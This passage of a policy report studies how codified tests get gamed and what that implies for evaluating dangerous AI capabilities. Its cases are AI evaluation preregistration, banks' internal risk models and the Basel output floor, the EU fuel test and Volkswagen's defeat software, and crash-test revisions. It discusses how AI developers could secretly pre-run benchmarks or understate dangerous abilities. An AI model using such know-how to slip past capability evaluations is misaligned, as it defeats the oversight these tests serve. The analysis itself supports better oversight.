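Registration also doesn't guarantee a minimum of quality. A sponsor can register a weak comparison, or an outcome that hardly matters to patients, and then report it faithfully. It can also use what it learned from earlier trials to pick an outcome likely to look good. Medicine has a separate check on design. According to Carro, Burnell and colleagues in *PREP-Eval*, most countries require regulators to approve a trial's methods in advance.

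### Proposals to register AI evaluations

Carro and colleagues want to bring this practice to AI, where they call it preregistration. In the first three of their protocol's six phases, the evaluators write down the evaluation's purpose, methods and planned analysis. They file this plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting any data, and at the end they file a report that explains every departure from it. The plan may be public, or it may be visible only to a trusted third party, which would suit tests that contain dangerous information.

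Critics commonly object that preregistration takes too much work at the start and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators need to do most of the planning anyway, and may change course as long as they say so. They concede that the protocol is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines. This is a serious concession, because developers often test a model in the last weeks before launch.

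AI evaluations are also much easier than clinical trials to run in secret before registration. A drug company can hardly treat thousands of patients and then register the trial as if it had not begun, but a developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and file its plan the next morning. Carro and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that reviewers could discourage it by requiring small changes to each plan, so that results obtained beforehand would no longer match. However, a developer could easily rerun the changed test, and it would already know roughly what to expect. Preregistration would be more reliable if an outside tester held the tasks until the developer had filed its plan.

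McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard calls for model reports to state whether the developer registered in advance how it would interpret the results. They argue that making such registration standard practice would help stop developers from moving the danger threshold after seeing the score. *Reproducibility* (2025) favours a preregistration mandate for AI research in general. It acknowledges that preregistration can lengthen projects and cause researchers more stress, and that publishing venues and reviewers would have to agree to the mandate.

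An agreement among publishers to require registration would bind academic researchers but not AI companies. Medical editors had power over drug companies because those companies wanted their trials in respected journals. An AI developer publishes its model report on its own website, where no editor can refuse it. A law or a powerful customer would therefore have to require developers to register their release tests.

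Preregistration is still rare in AI. Ghosh and colleagues' database of evaluation results has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. They added the field themselves, so the gap partly reflects the lack of a customary place to publish such a link. The UK AI Security Institute is one exception. According to Carro and colleagues, the institute uses preregistration in its own work and says that this speeds the work up.

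A developer that registered its hacking test and reported the score faithfully could still have chosen a test that misses how attackers work. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post on a related proposal, warns that registering a plan doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to. Registration may only make researchers more aware when their measure drifts from their question.

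## Banks' own risk models and the fixed minimum placed under them

Registration lets the sponsor choose the test and fixes only when it must choose. Bank regulators have tried other approaches to a similar problem, measuring the risk of a bank's loans. In 1988 they agreed on one method for every bank. From 2007 they let large banks use their own methods, and in 2017 they agreed to set a fixed minimum for the results.

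### What a loan costs a bank in capital

Most of the money a bank lends belongs to depositors and other creditors. The rest is the bank's capital, which belongs to its shareholders and is used up first when loans lose money. Governments insure deposits and may rescue large banks, so shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that this gives banks a reason to take more risk than is good for society. Regulators therefore require a minimum amount of capital.

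The minimum capital a bank must hold depends on the risk weights of its assets, so banks gain from low weights. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets and lends €1 million to a furniture maker. If the rule gives the loan a risk weight of 100%, the loan requires €80,000 of capital. With a weight of 50%, it would require €40,000, and the bank could use the other €40,000 to support more lending.

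The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issued the first Basel standard, Basel I, in 1988. The committee is made up of central banks and supervisors, and its standards take effect through national rules. Basel I had five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Corporate loans in good standing got 100%, however risky the company was. If the furniture maker pays 5% interest and a speculative property developer pays 8%, the loan to the developer earns €30,000 more a year but requires the same €80,000 of capital. Critics soon objected that the rule rewarded banks for holding the riskiest loans in each class.

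A bank that responds to this incentive still meets the requirement, but its loans are riskier than the weights imply. This resembles training to the test. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low weights for securities backed by home loans attracted so much investment that these securities became important to the whole financial system. Critics objected to fixed weights early on, but the replacement, Basel II, didn't take effect until 2007. For nearly two decades the standard treated very different companies alike, which is the drawback that opponents of codified AI tests have in mind.

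### Letting large banks use their own models

Basel II let banks choose between a standard approach, which kept the 100% weight for companies without an external credit rating, and an approach based on their own models. A bank using its own models estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year. In the more advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much the bank would lose. A formula set by the regulator turns these estimates into a risk weight.

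*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives the weight for a loan with typical terms as about 90% if the bank estimates a 1.5% chance of default, and about 75% if it estimates 0.8%. The lower estimate reduces the capital required for the furniture maker's loan from €72,000 to €60,000. The company will probably survive the year whichever estimate is better, so judging between them requires the default rate across many loans.

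In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a risk model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined the model before it could affect capital requirements. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults. AI developers rarely face checks this strict when they choose a test. Even so, bank supervisors found it hard to notice a small bias in each model, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

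### German loans with two estimates of the same risk

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans to check banks' estimates against what happened. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted their own models, and these accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others still under the standard approach, for which it reported estimates that did not affect its capital.

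| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Own estimates set the capital | Standard approach still applied |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% and 3.0% | 1.9% and 2.6% |
| Average risk weight by the Basel II formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Average loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimates of default rates, the estimates were lower than actual defaults in all five years. For the other loans, the estimates roughly matched defaults in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis can't easily explain this difference, since both groups went through it. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, the loans under their own models would have required €34.7 billion more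 capital, an increase of 76%.

The two groups contained different borrowers, so the researchers also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year. One bank already used its own model to set the capital requirement for the loan, while the other was still waiting for approval to do so. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but the estimates that counted towards capital were 22 to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

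Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the underestimates, because the approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk, although the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The underestimates were larger at banks with less capital to spare, and in the version of the approach that left more to the bank's judgement.

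Banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate hardly changed. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual defaults by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their findings are not about fraud. Staff who make many defensible choices, each slightly favourable to the bank, could produce the same result. The study covers one country over five years and doesn't compare the missing capital with possible benefits, such as the extra lending by these banks. Its comparison of two estimates for the same company is still much stronger evidence than anything available on AI developers' tests, where outsiders seldom see even one full set of results.

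### American banks that shared a loan

Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States, where several banks often share one large loan. From 2010 to 2013, fifteen very large banks reported their estimates for 14,870 such loans to the authorities. The researchers compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

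Some of this is honest disagreement. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found from similar data that lenders disagree more when loans are larger and when their views of credit models differ. But honest disagreement shouldn't depend on how much capital a bank has. Plosser and Santos found that when a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default risk were on average 0.07 points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks short of capital and well-capitalised ones reached about one percentage point.

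The link between low capital and low risk estimates also appeared within individual banks over time, so it can't be explained by some banks being consistently more cautious than others. It was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of weakly capitalised banks also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks may have put less of what they knew into their estimates.

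This study measures disagreement between banks and doesn't show whose estimates were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet set their capital. Still, it is worrying that the banks with the thinnest protection against losses reported the lowest risks. Plosser and Santos note that unravelling, in which firms reveal everything because silence looks bad, fails here because a bank that reports honestly has to hold more capital. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability faces a similar disincentive, because it may have to delay a launch or pay for stronger safeguards.

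### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 international banks to rate the same set of governments, banks and companies. Its report, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), found that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed in how much risk they assigned. For some outliers, these differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two points in either direction. A bank with €10 billion of capital could thus have reported risk-weighted assets of €83 billion or €125 billion instead of €100 billion for the same loans, giving a ratio of 12% or 8%.

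Most banks fell within a narrower range. The committee's wider study of more than 100 banks found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks held, as the rules intended. Some outliers were stricter than the rest, which one wouldn't expect if every bank were trying to hold less capital. Even so, a reader comparing a bank that reported a 12% capital ratio with one that reported 8% couldn't tell whether the first was safer or only more optimistic about its risks.

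The ratings varied least for companies and most for governments. The committee suggested that this may be partly because governments rarely default, which leaves little data for estimating their risk.

### A floor under the banks' models

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Its *Basel III* (2017) explains that many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the financial crisis. The main remedy is the output floor, for which a bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved methods and once with the standard approach. According to KPMG's *Basel Committee revised standards* (2017), the bank must use the higher of the first result and 72.5% of the second.

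Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard approach and €60 billion under its own models. The floor is €72.5 billion, so this figure replaces the €60 billion. With a minimum of 8%, the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. If its models had given €80 billion, the floor would have had no effect. According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, the bank must also disclose the result of the standard calculation, so readers can see how much its models lower the figure.

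The floor limits the bias but doesn't remove it. A bank whose honest figure is €90 billion can still lower its estimates until they total €72.5 billion, the minimum the floor allows. The floor also applies only to the total, so a bank can report a very low figure for one kind of loan if its other figures are high enough. Suppose the standard €100 billion consists of €40 billion for mortgages and €60 billion for companies. If a bank's models give €15 billion for mortgages and €60 billion for companies, its total of €75 billion is above the floor, even though its mortgage figure is more than 60% below the standard one.

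Once the floor binds, lower risk estimates no longer reduce the bank's capital requirement, but the weakness of Basel I partly returns. Every additional €1 million loan with a standard weight of 100% adds €58,000 to the requirement, whether the borrower is the furniture maker or the property developer. The committee reduced this problem by revising the standard approach. Davis Polk's *Basel Committee Finalizes Basel III Reforms* (2017) describes the new version as more detailed and more sensitive to risk. The quality of such a floor depends on the fixed method used to calculate it, so somebody has to keep that method up to date.

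### The objections to the floor

Banks object that a floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk and raises the cost of safe lending. For example, a bank might hold €1 million of mortgages with a standard risk weight of 30%, which its own model puts at 10%. The model implies €8,000 of capital, but if the bank is bound by the floor, the mortgages add €17,400 to its capital requirement. If the model is right, borrowers pay for a risk that doesn't exist, or the bank moves its money into riskier loans that earn more for the same capital.

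The expected costs of the reforms were considerable. iiab.live's *Basel III* cites a 2020 European Banking Authority estimate that the reforms as a whole would raise minimum required capital in the EU by 18.5%, and reports that they would reduce capital ratios most in Sweden and Denmark. In the United States, Wiener (2026) argues in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* that banks had sidelined mortgage lending and that lower requirements would bring them back.

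The objection depends on banks' models being able to identify safe loans and measure how safe they are. The evidence that they can identify safe loans is stronger than the evidence that they can measure the risk accurately. In the German data, banks underestimated risk by the largest proportion for the companies that looked safest, because the formula gives banks the most benefit from a small reduction when the estimated risk is already low. Those were loans to companies, so the finding may not hold for mortgages. But it gives regulators a reason to doubt the largest discounts, which are the ones the floor removes.

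A theoretical objection to a stricter minimum is that it could make banks' models worse. In *Rational blinders*, Colliard (2013) considers a regulator that knows less about risk than the banks. If the regulator raises minimum capital to make up for unreliable models, banks lend less, and this encourages more of them to adopt optimistic models. The paper predates the output floor, which works differently because it removes the reward for optimism below a certain point. Still, the result suggests that regulators should also give banks a reason to report accurately. Plosser and Santos observe that the American rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly.

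### Adoption by the end of 2026

Nine years after the agreement, neither the EU, the UK nor the United States applies the full floor. The EU's 2024 regulation set it at 50% from January 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published final rules in January 2026. They start on January 1, 2027, after a one-year deferral, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). The floor has a transition period until 2030, according to Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?*. In *PS1/26* (2026), the PRA says it also expects the floor to make competition between banks fairer. Fairness is a real concern because only the largest banks could afford their own models. Behn and colleagues found that German banks with such models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

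American regulators have proposed going further. In March 2026 they withdrew a disputed plan from 2023 and proposed that banks with at least $700 billion in assets use a single, largely standardised method. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the proposal would remove banks' own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. But the Federal Reserve (2026) expected the proposals to reduce large banks' capital requirements modestly, so a regulator can take the choice of method away from companies without making the overall requirement stricter. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline. On December 1, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected a final vote that month.

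### What an AI version would need

The design is an appealing model for AI because it leaves developers some freedom while limiting how much they can gain from it. The output floor is simple to apply because both calculations give a figure in euros and the regulator can take the higher one, but scores on two hacking tests have no common unit. An AI rule could instead limit how far a developer's own tests can lower the safeguards required. Suppose a rule has four levels of protection, and a shared method places a model at level 3. The developer could use its own tests to argue for level 2 but never for level 1, and it would have to publish both results. If its own tests indicated level 4, level 4 would apply.

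A fixed minimum works only if the shared method behind it errs on the strict side. The standard approach for banks usually gives a higher capital requirement than their own models, so banks that use their own models get a reduction from a cautious starting point. An ageing test of dangerous AI abilities can understate the risk, and a minimum based on it would then be too low to restrain any developer, even if developers didn't also treat it as a maximum. It would be safer to start by requiring a high level of protection for any model above a certain size or general ability, and to let developers use their own tests to justify a limited reduction.

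An economy can tolerate a loan formula that takes ten years to replace, but the shared AI method would need to be revised much faster. A statute could therefore set the minimum level and leave the method to a standards board.

The best evidence in the German and American studies came from independent estimates of the same risk, made by parties with different amounts to gain. Regulators could check AI developers' tests in a similar way, by having two or three outside teams test the same model and comparing their results with the developer's. If developers resemble banks, their tests may be fairly reliable for ranking their own models by danger but much less reliable for judging whether a model has reached a threshold.

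Borrowers default often enough to expose a bad risk model, an advantage that banking has over AI. In 2008 the German data included 51,332 lending relationships under banks' own models. Underestimating the default rate by one percentage point would mean about 500 more defaults than predicted within a year. Banks had this feedback and a duty to correct their models every year, yet their estimates stayed too low throughout the period.

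Catastrophes would give a regulator almost no feedback of this kind. Suppose developers' tests imply that each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. With fifty such models in use, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is still 61%, compared with 95% if the tests are right. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the tests. Lesser harms are more informative. If companies reported break-ins and investigators could identify the models that attackers used, regulators could compare the reports with developers' hacking tests. There is no similar supply of cases for checking tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons.

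Bank regulators faced a milder version of this problem with borrowers that rarely default, and the 2017 reforms restricted the use of the most advanced models for loans to them. The standard weights for these loans are also hard to check against experience, but a bank can't lower them when it runs short of capital.

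## Fuel and crash tests for cars

A legal minimum weakens when its test method goes out of date, as happened with the European Union's fuel test for cars. The EU last amended the test in the 1990s and began to replace it only in September 2017. By then, new cars used about 39% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. Crash tests also lose value as carmakers learn to pass them, but the organisations that rate crash safety have added new tests when that happened. Every carmaker faces the same test in both cases, so the contrast suggests that updating a codified test helps keep it useful.

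### The New European Driving Cycle

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) describe the old fuel test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A laboratory put a car on a treadmill, and a professional driver took it through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations, with separate cycles for city and highway driving. The laboratory calculated fuel consumption from the exhaust gases it captured. A separate test measured how air and road resistance slow a coasting car, and the laboratory set the treadmill's resistance to match. Burning a litre of petrol releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide (CO2), so the fuel test also gave the official figure for CO2 emissions.

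In 2009, after about ten years of slow progress under voluntary commitments, the EU set binding limits on the average official CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, with heavy fines for exceeding them. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the official figure.

Outside laboratories ran the tests, but carmakers paid them, and the rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars. A carmaker could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the car's seams, take off the side mirrors, overinflate the tyres and tune the engine for the exact speeds in the test cycle. The rules specified how the car was driven but left much of its preparation open, like an AI protocol that specifies the tasks but not the harness.

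### How the gap grew

Since 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official fuel figures with fuel use on the road. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) combined data from drivers' logs, fuel cards, company fleets and magazine tests, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The gap grew from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. The table gives their estimates for the average new car in the EU, based on a German website where drivers record their fuel use.

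| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The gap grew by about 1 percentage point a year until 2007, when the EU announced its limits, and then by about 3 points a year until 2015, as Goodhart's law would predict. Reynaert and Sallee found the same turning point in Dutch fuel-card records covering more than 250,000 drivers. In their data, the gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007 but exceeded 50% for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official test results since the rules began did not occur on the road.

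The gap grew partly because the test became outdated. By 2017 almost every new car had air conditioning and an elaborate entertainment system, which both stayed off during the test. But Tietge and colleagues cite several studies that attribute most of the increase to loopholes and to cars optimised for the test cycle. For example, when independent organisations measured cars' road resistance, they got higher values than the manufacturers had submitted. One study estimated that the manufacturers' lower values explained more than a third of the gap.

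The timing also suggests optimisation. A model's gap usually jumped when the maker launched a new generation or a major facelift, then levelled off. These launches needed a new approval. If traffic or driving habits had caused the growth, the gap would have widened for both old and new designs.

The gap stopped growing after 2015, possibly because carmakers had already met that year's target or had used up the loopholes. Diesel cars, which had larger gaps, were also losing market share.

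Even this flawed test may have done some good. Estimated on-road emissions fell by only 1% from 2001 to 2007, under voluntary commitments, but by 9% from 2007 to 2015. Fuel prices and the recession may explain some of the later fall, but these figures give little reason to think Europe would have done better without a binding rule.

### Comparisons between makers

The understatement also differed between makers, so the test could rank cars wrongly. On the German website, the average gap for 2017 cars was 24% for Honda and Mazda and 37% for all makers. Premium makers such as Daimler had the largest gaps. Suppose a Mazda had official emissions of 125 g/km and a typical rival had 115. With those average gaps, the Mazda would emit 155 g/km on the road and the rival about 158. A buyer who chose the rival for its lower official emissions would get the car that emitted more, and a government that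 taxed cars by official emissions would wrongly tax the rival less.

Redesign dates also distorted comparisons between cars. The gap between official and real-world figures rose steeply for the Opel Astra and the Volkswagen Golf after redesigns in 2008 and 2009, but the Škoda Octavia's gap reached a similar level only after its own redesign in 2013. In the years between, official figures made the Octavia look worse relative to those two cars than it was.

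Some of the difference between makers has other causes, such as the share of hybrids they sell and how their customers drive. Reynaert and Sallee found a similar rise for all makers in the Dutch data, which end in 2015. How badly the test distorted comparisons between makers is therefore less certain than how much it understated fuel use.

Carmakers had a reason to exploit the test. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a binding limit roughly tripled what a single firm gained from gaming the test when all its rivals were honest. Car buyers also gained on balance, even when they believed the misleading figures, because makers passed on some of their savings in lower prices. The losses fell on people harmed by the extra emissions. An AI danger test could have the same problem, since customers may benefit from a model that reaches the market cheaply while other people bear the risk.

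### The new cycle and the meters

The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff used the German website to compare the two tests in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026). For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% with NEDC figures and about 8% with WLTP figures.

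In the same German data, the gap under the new test also grew, reaching about 12% for cars registered in 2023, though it seems to have levelled off in 2024. ICCT (2016) had predicted that the new test would have shortcomings too, and recommended that independent bodies test randomly chosen production cars and that the EU measure CO2 on the road.

Since 2021, the EU has required new cars to carry a meter that records distance travelled and the fuel or electricity used. Carmakers and national authorities collect the readings, and the European Commission must monitor whether the official figures remain realistic. The *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), its first analysis, put the average gap between official and recorded figures at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels registered in 2021. The sample covered only 7% of that year's new cars and contained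 too many heavy ones.

Díaz and colleagues analysed later data on about 7.8 million cars. Leaving out plug-in hybrids, they found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Both figures are higher than the German website's, probably because its users mostly drive private cars, which tend to have smaller gaps than company cars. The gap still varied by maker, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat.

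### On-road tests after the Volkswagen scandal

The fuel gap came mostly from practices that the rules allowed, but the Volkswagen scandal of 2015 involved deliberate fraud. The company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory test and fully controlled emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, only during that test. Clean Energy Wire (2024) links the scandal to the later change in test procedure.

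From 2016 the EU phased in on-road tests for nitrogen oxides, in which a car carries portable measuring equipment through ordinary traffic. Software finds a varied trip harder to recognise than a fixed series of speeds. But the on-road limit covers air pollutants, not fuel use. In a 2017 statement, reposted by Brave New Europe as *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, the ICCT called for a similar limit on the gap between official and real-world fuel use. On-board fuel meters now measure that gap, but there is still no limit on it. EU law requires the Commission to assess a mechanism that would start adjusting carmakers' results for real-world emissions only in 2030.

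### A known error in the figures for plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol or diesel engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains, have by far the largest gap between test and road emissions. On September 3, 2026, the European Environment Agency (2026) published the newest meter data, which cover about 9 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed the data in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km in the official test. Ordinary combustion cars emitted only slightly more on the road, at 169 g/km. A year earlier, new plug-in hybrids had emitted 138 g/km on the road and 28 g/km in the test, so road emissions rose even though the official figure fell.

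The main cause is the utility factor, the share of distance that the official calculation assumes a plug-in hybrid travels on its battery. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km when it runs on its engine and nothing when it runs on its battery. With a utility factor of 80%, its official figure is 30 g/km. If its owner rarely charges it and it covers only 30% of its distance on the battery, it emits an average of 105 g/km.

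In 2023 the Commission adopted two corrections to the factor, and the second was due to apply to newly approved models from November 29, 2026. One day before that date, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). According to the blogger LeRaffl (*Good on Paper*, 2026), the postponement would cover plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, and an EU committee is due to vote on it on December 8.

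The Commission's stated reasons for the freeze are continuity, consistency and less paperwork for carmakers. Carmakers also have money at stake, because a company that exceeds its CO2 target pays €95 per gram for every car it registered that year. Missing the target by 2 grams on 500,000 cars costs €95 million. T&E reports that the carmakers' association had been pushing to cancel the correction. Companies had known about this change since 2023, though a stable rule helps them plan. If the committee approves the freeze, the EU will keep using a factor that its own data contradict, although it has already written a better one.

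### A crash test for the front corner

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit funded by insurers. By 2012 virtually every car earned its top rating, "good", in a long-running frontal test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But IIHS found that frontal crashes still killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars, and that about a quarter of these crashes involved only the front corner. The car's main front beams often miss the obstacle in such crashes, so the cabin and other parts must absorb most of the energy.

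IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes a crash test that IIHS added to its ratings. A car going 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with 25% of its width, on the driver's side. The rating depends on how far the cabin deforms, on measurements from a dummy in the driver's seat, and on how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. At first, only about 10% of the cars tested were rated good, and 40% were rated poor. The new test distinguished between cars again after scores on the older test had become saturated.

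Thirteen carmakers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

### The side that nobody tested

IIHS tested only the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. In 2016 it repeated the crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating. The others ranged from poor to acceptable. The Toyota RAV4's structure held up well on the driver's side, but the cabin deformed severely on the passenger's side, according to Collision Repair's *Vehicles with good driver-side protection may not offer the same to passengers* (2016).

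Carmakers had clearly designed for the test, though partly with the institute's approval. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, according to *IIHS Reports Poorer Protection for Passengers in Small Overlap Test* (2016), a reposted news article. Toyota told the trade press that its newer designs, beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both sides.

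When IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, none of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). By 2023, virtually every vehicle the institute tested earned a good rating on both sides. IIHS had also considered choosing the side at random, as it does when testing roof strength, according to Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. If it had done so from the start, a maker that strengthened only one side would have risked a bad rating. AI testers could get a similar effect by drawing each model's tasks at random from a large pool.

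Even the one-sided redesigns protected drivers. Taping over a test car's seams lowers its official fuel consumption without saving the customer any fuel, but a maker can hardly do well in a crash test without building a car that withstands that crash. A codified test is safer to optimise for when the easiest way to pass it is to make the improvement it is meant to encourage.

### Ratings and drivers' deaths

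IIHS has checked its ratings against deaths on the road. Its researchers calculated the number of drivers killed per police-reported frontal crash between 2012 and 2020. They adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for characteristics of the driver.

| Driver-side rating | Risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor rating |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower |

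Federal crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covers all frontal crashes. IIHS argues that the effect is probably much larger in the crashes that the test imitates. If a quarter of the deaths happened in such crashes and the better structures helped only there, a 12% reduction overall would mean that deaths in them fell by almost half. That is possible, but some of the difference may come from other safety improvements in well-rated cars.

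The study also finds hardly any difference between cars rated good and those rated acceptable, so buyers may learn little more from the top grade than from the one below it. It doesn't cover the passenger-side test, because the passenger seat is often empty. The institute was also evaluating its own programme.

### Revision every three years

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which has published crash-test results since 1997, revises its tests on a timetable. Euro NCAP (2025) announced its largest revision since 2009, to take effect in 2026, and said it would update its protocols every three years. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives 2029 and 2032 as the next dates. Carmakers, who design cars years ahead, can therefore prepare for a change but can't count on keeping the old test. By the earlier break-even estimates,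 most AI tests would need revising more often.

Euro NCAP is also moving some checks out of controlled conditions. From 2026, it will test whether cars identify speed limits correctly on public roads, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

The programme is voluntary, but its rules limit selective reporting. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* allows a carmaker, a Euro NCAP member or a third party to nominate a model for testing. A carmaker that expects a bad result may therefore still have its model rated, even if it doesn't nominate it.

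### What kept the crash tests useful

| | European fuel test | IIHS small-overlap tests | Euro NCAP ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the test | EU authorities | A nonprofit organisation funded by insurers | A voluntary rating programme |
| Revision | None from the 1990s until 2017 | New tests when weaknesses appear | Every three years |
| Check against real use | No official large-scale check until the meters of 2021 | Studies of deaths in crashes | Some tests on public roads from 2026 |
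| What depends on the result | Legal approval, fines and taxes | Ratings and safety awards | Ratings |

Legal force alone doesn't explain why the fuel test did worse. American fuel figures also have legal consequences, but ICCT (2017) found that the gap grew more slowly in the United States than in the EU between 2001 and 2014. American rules are much more explicit about the test car and procedure, and require independent checks of randomly chosen production cars. Europe could probably have had a legally binding test with a smaller gap if it had specified the test settings more tightly and checked them.

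But legal force makes a known error harder to correct, because a correction can immediately cost companies money. IIHS had a new test about sixteen months after its passenger-side finding and didn't need carmakers' consent. The EU took about five years to get from ICCT's first report on the fuel gap to the new test cycle, and it may now postpone the correction for plug-in hybrids by three more. The plug-in case also suggests that a timetable isn't enough if the body that sets it can suspend it under industry pressure.

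Cars kept getting different scores on the fuel test, so it never looked saturated, and checks against real use were essential for detecting its problem. Data from drivers and meters showed the gap, but closing it required a rule that made someone act on the data. For AI, such a rule could require the owner of a test to revise it when outside evidence shows that it understates what models can do.

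Rating bodies can't keep a badly rated car off the market, so they can't enforce a minimum standard. A law that made AI developers submit their models to a standards board would create an enforceable minimum. But if it also attached fines or launch delays to the results, developers would have the same reason to lobby the board that carmakers have to lobby the Commission. The board would need secure funding and protection from political orders to postpone its revisions.

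## METR's time horizon: a shared AI measure that is revised as models improve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, maintains a test much as a standards board might. Its time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR owns the tasks, runs the models itself and has revised the measure twice since introducing it in March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. No rule requires developers to use the time horizon, so it isn't a codified evaluation, but it is a good case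 for checking whether a shared AI test can keep pace with the models.

### From timed tasks to one number

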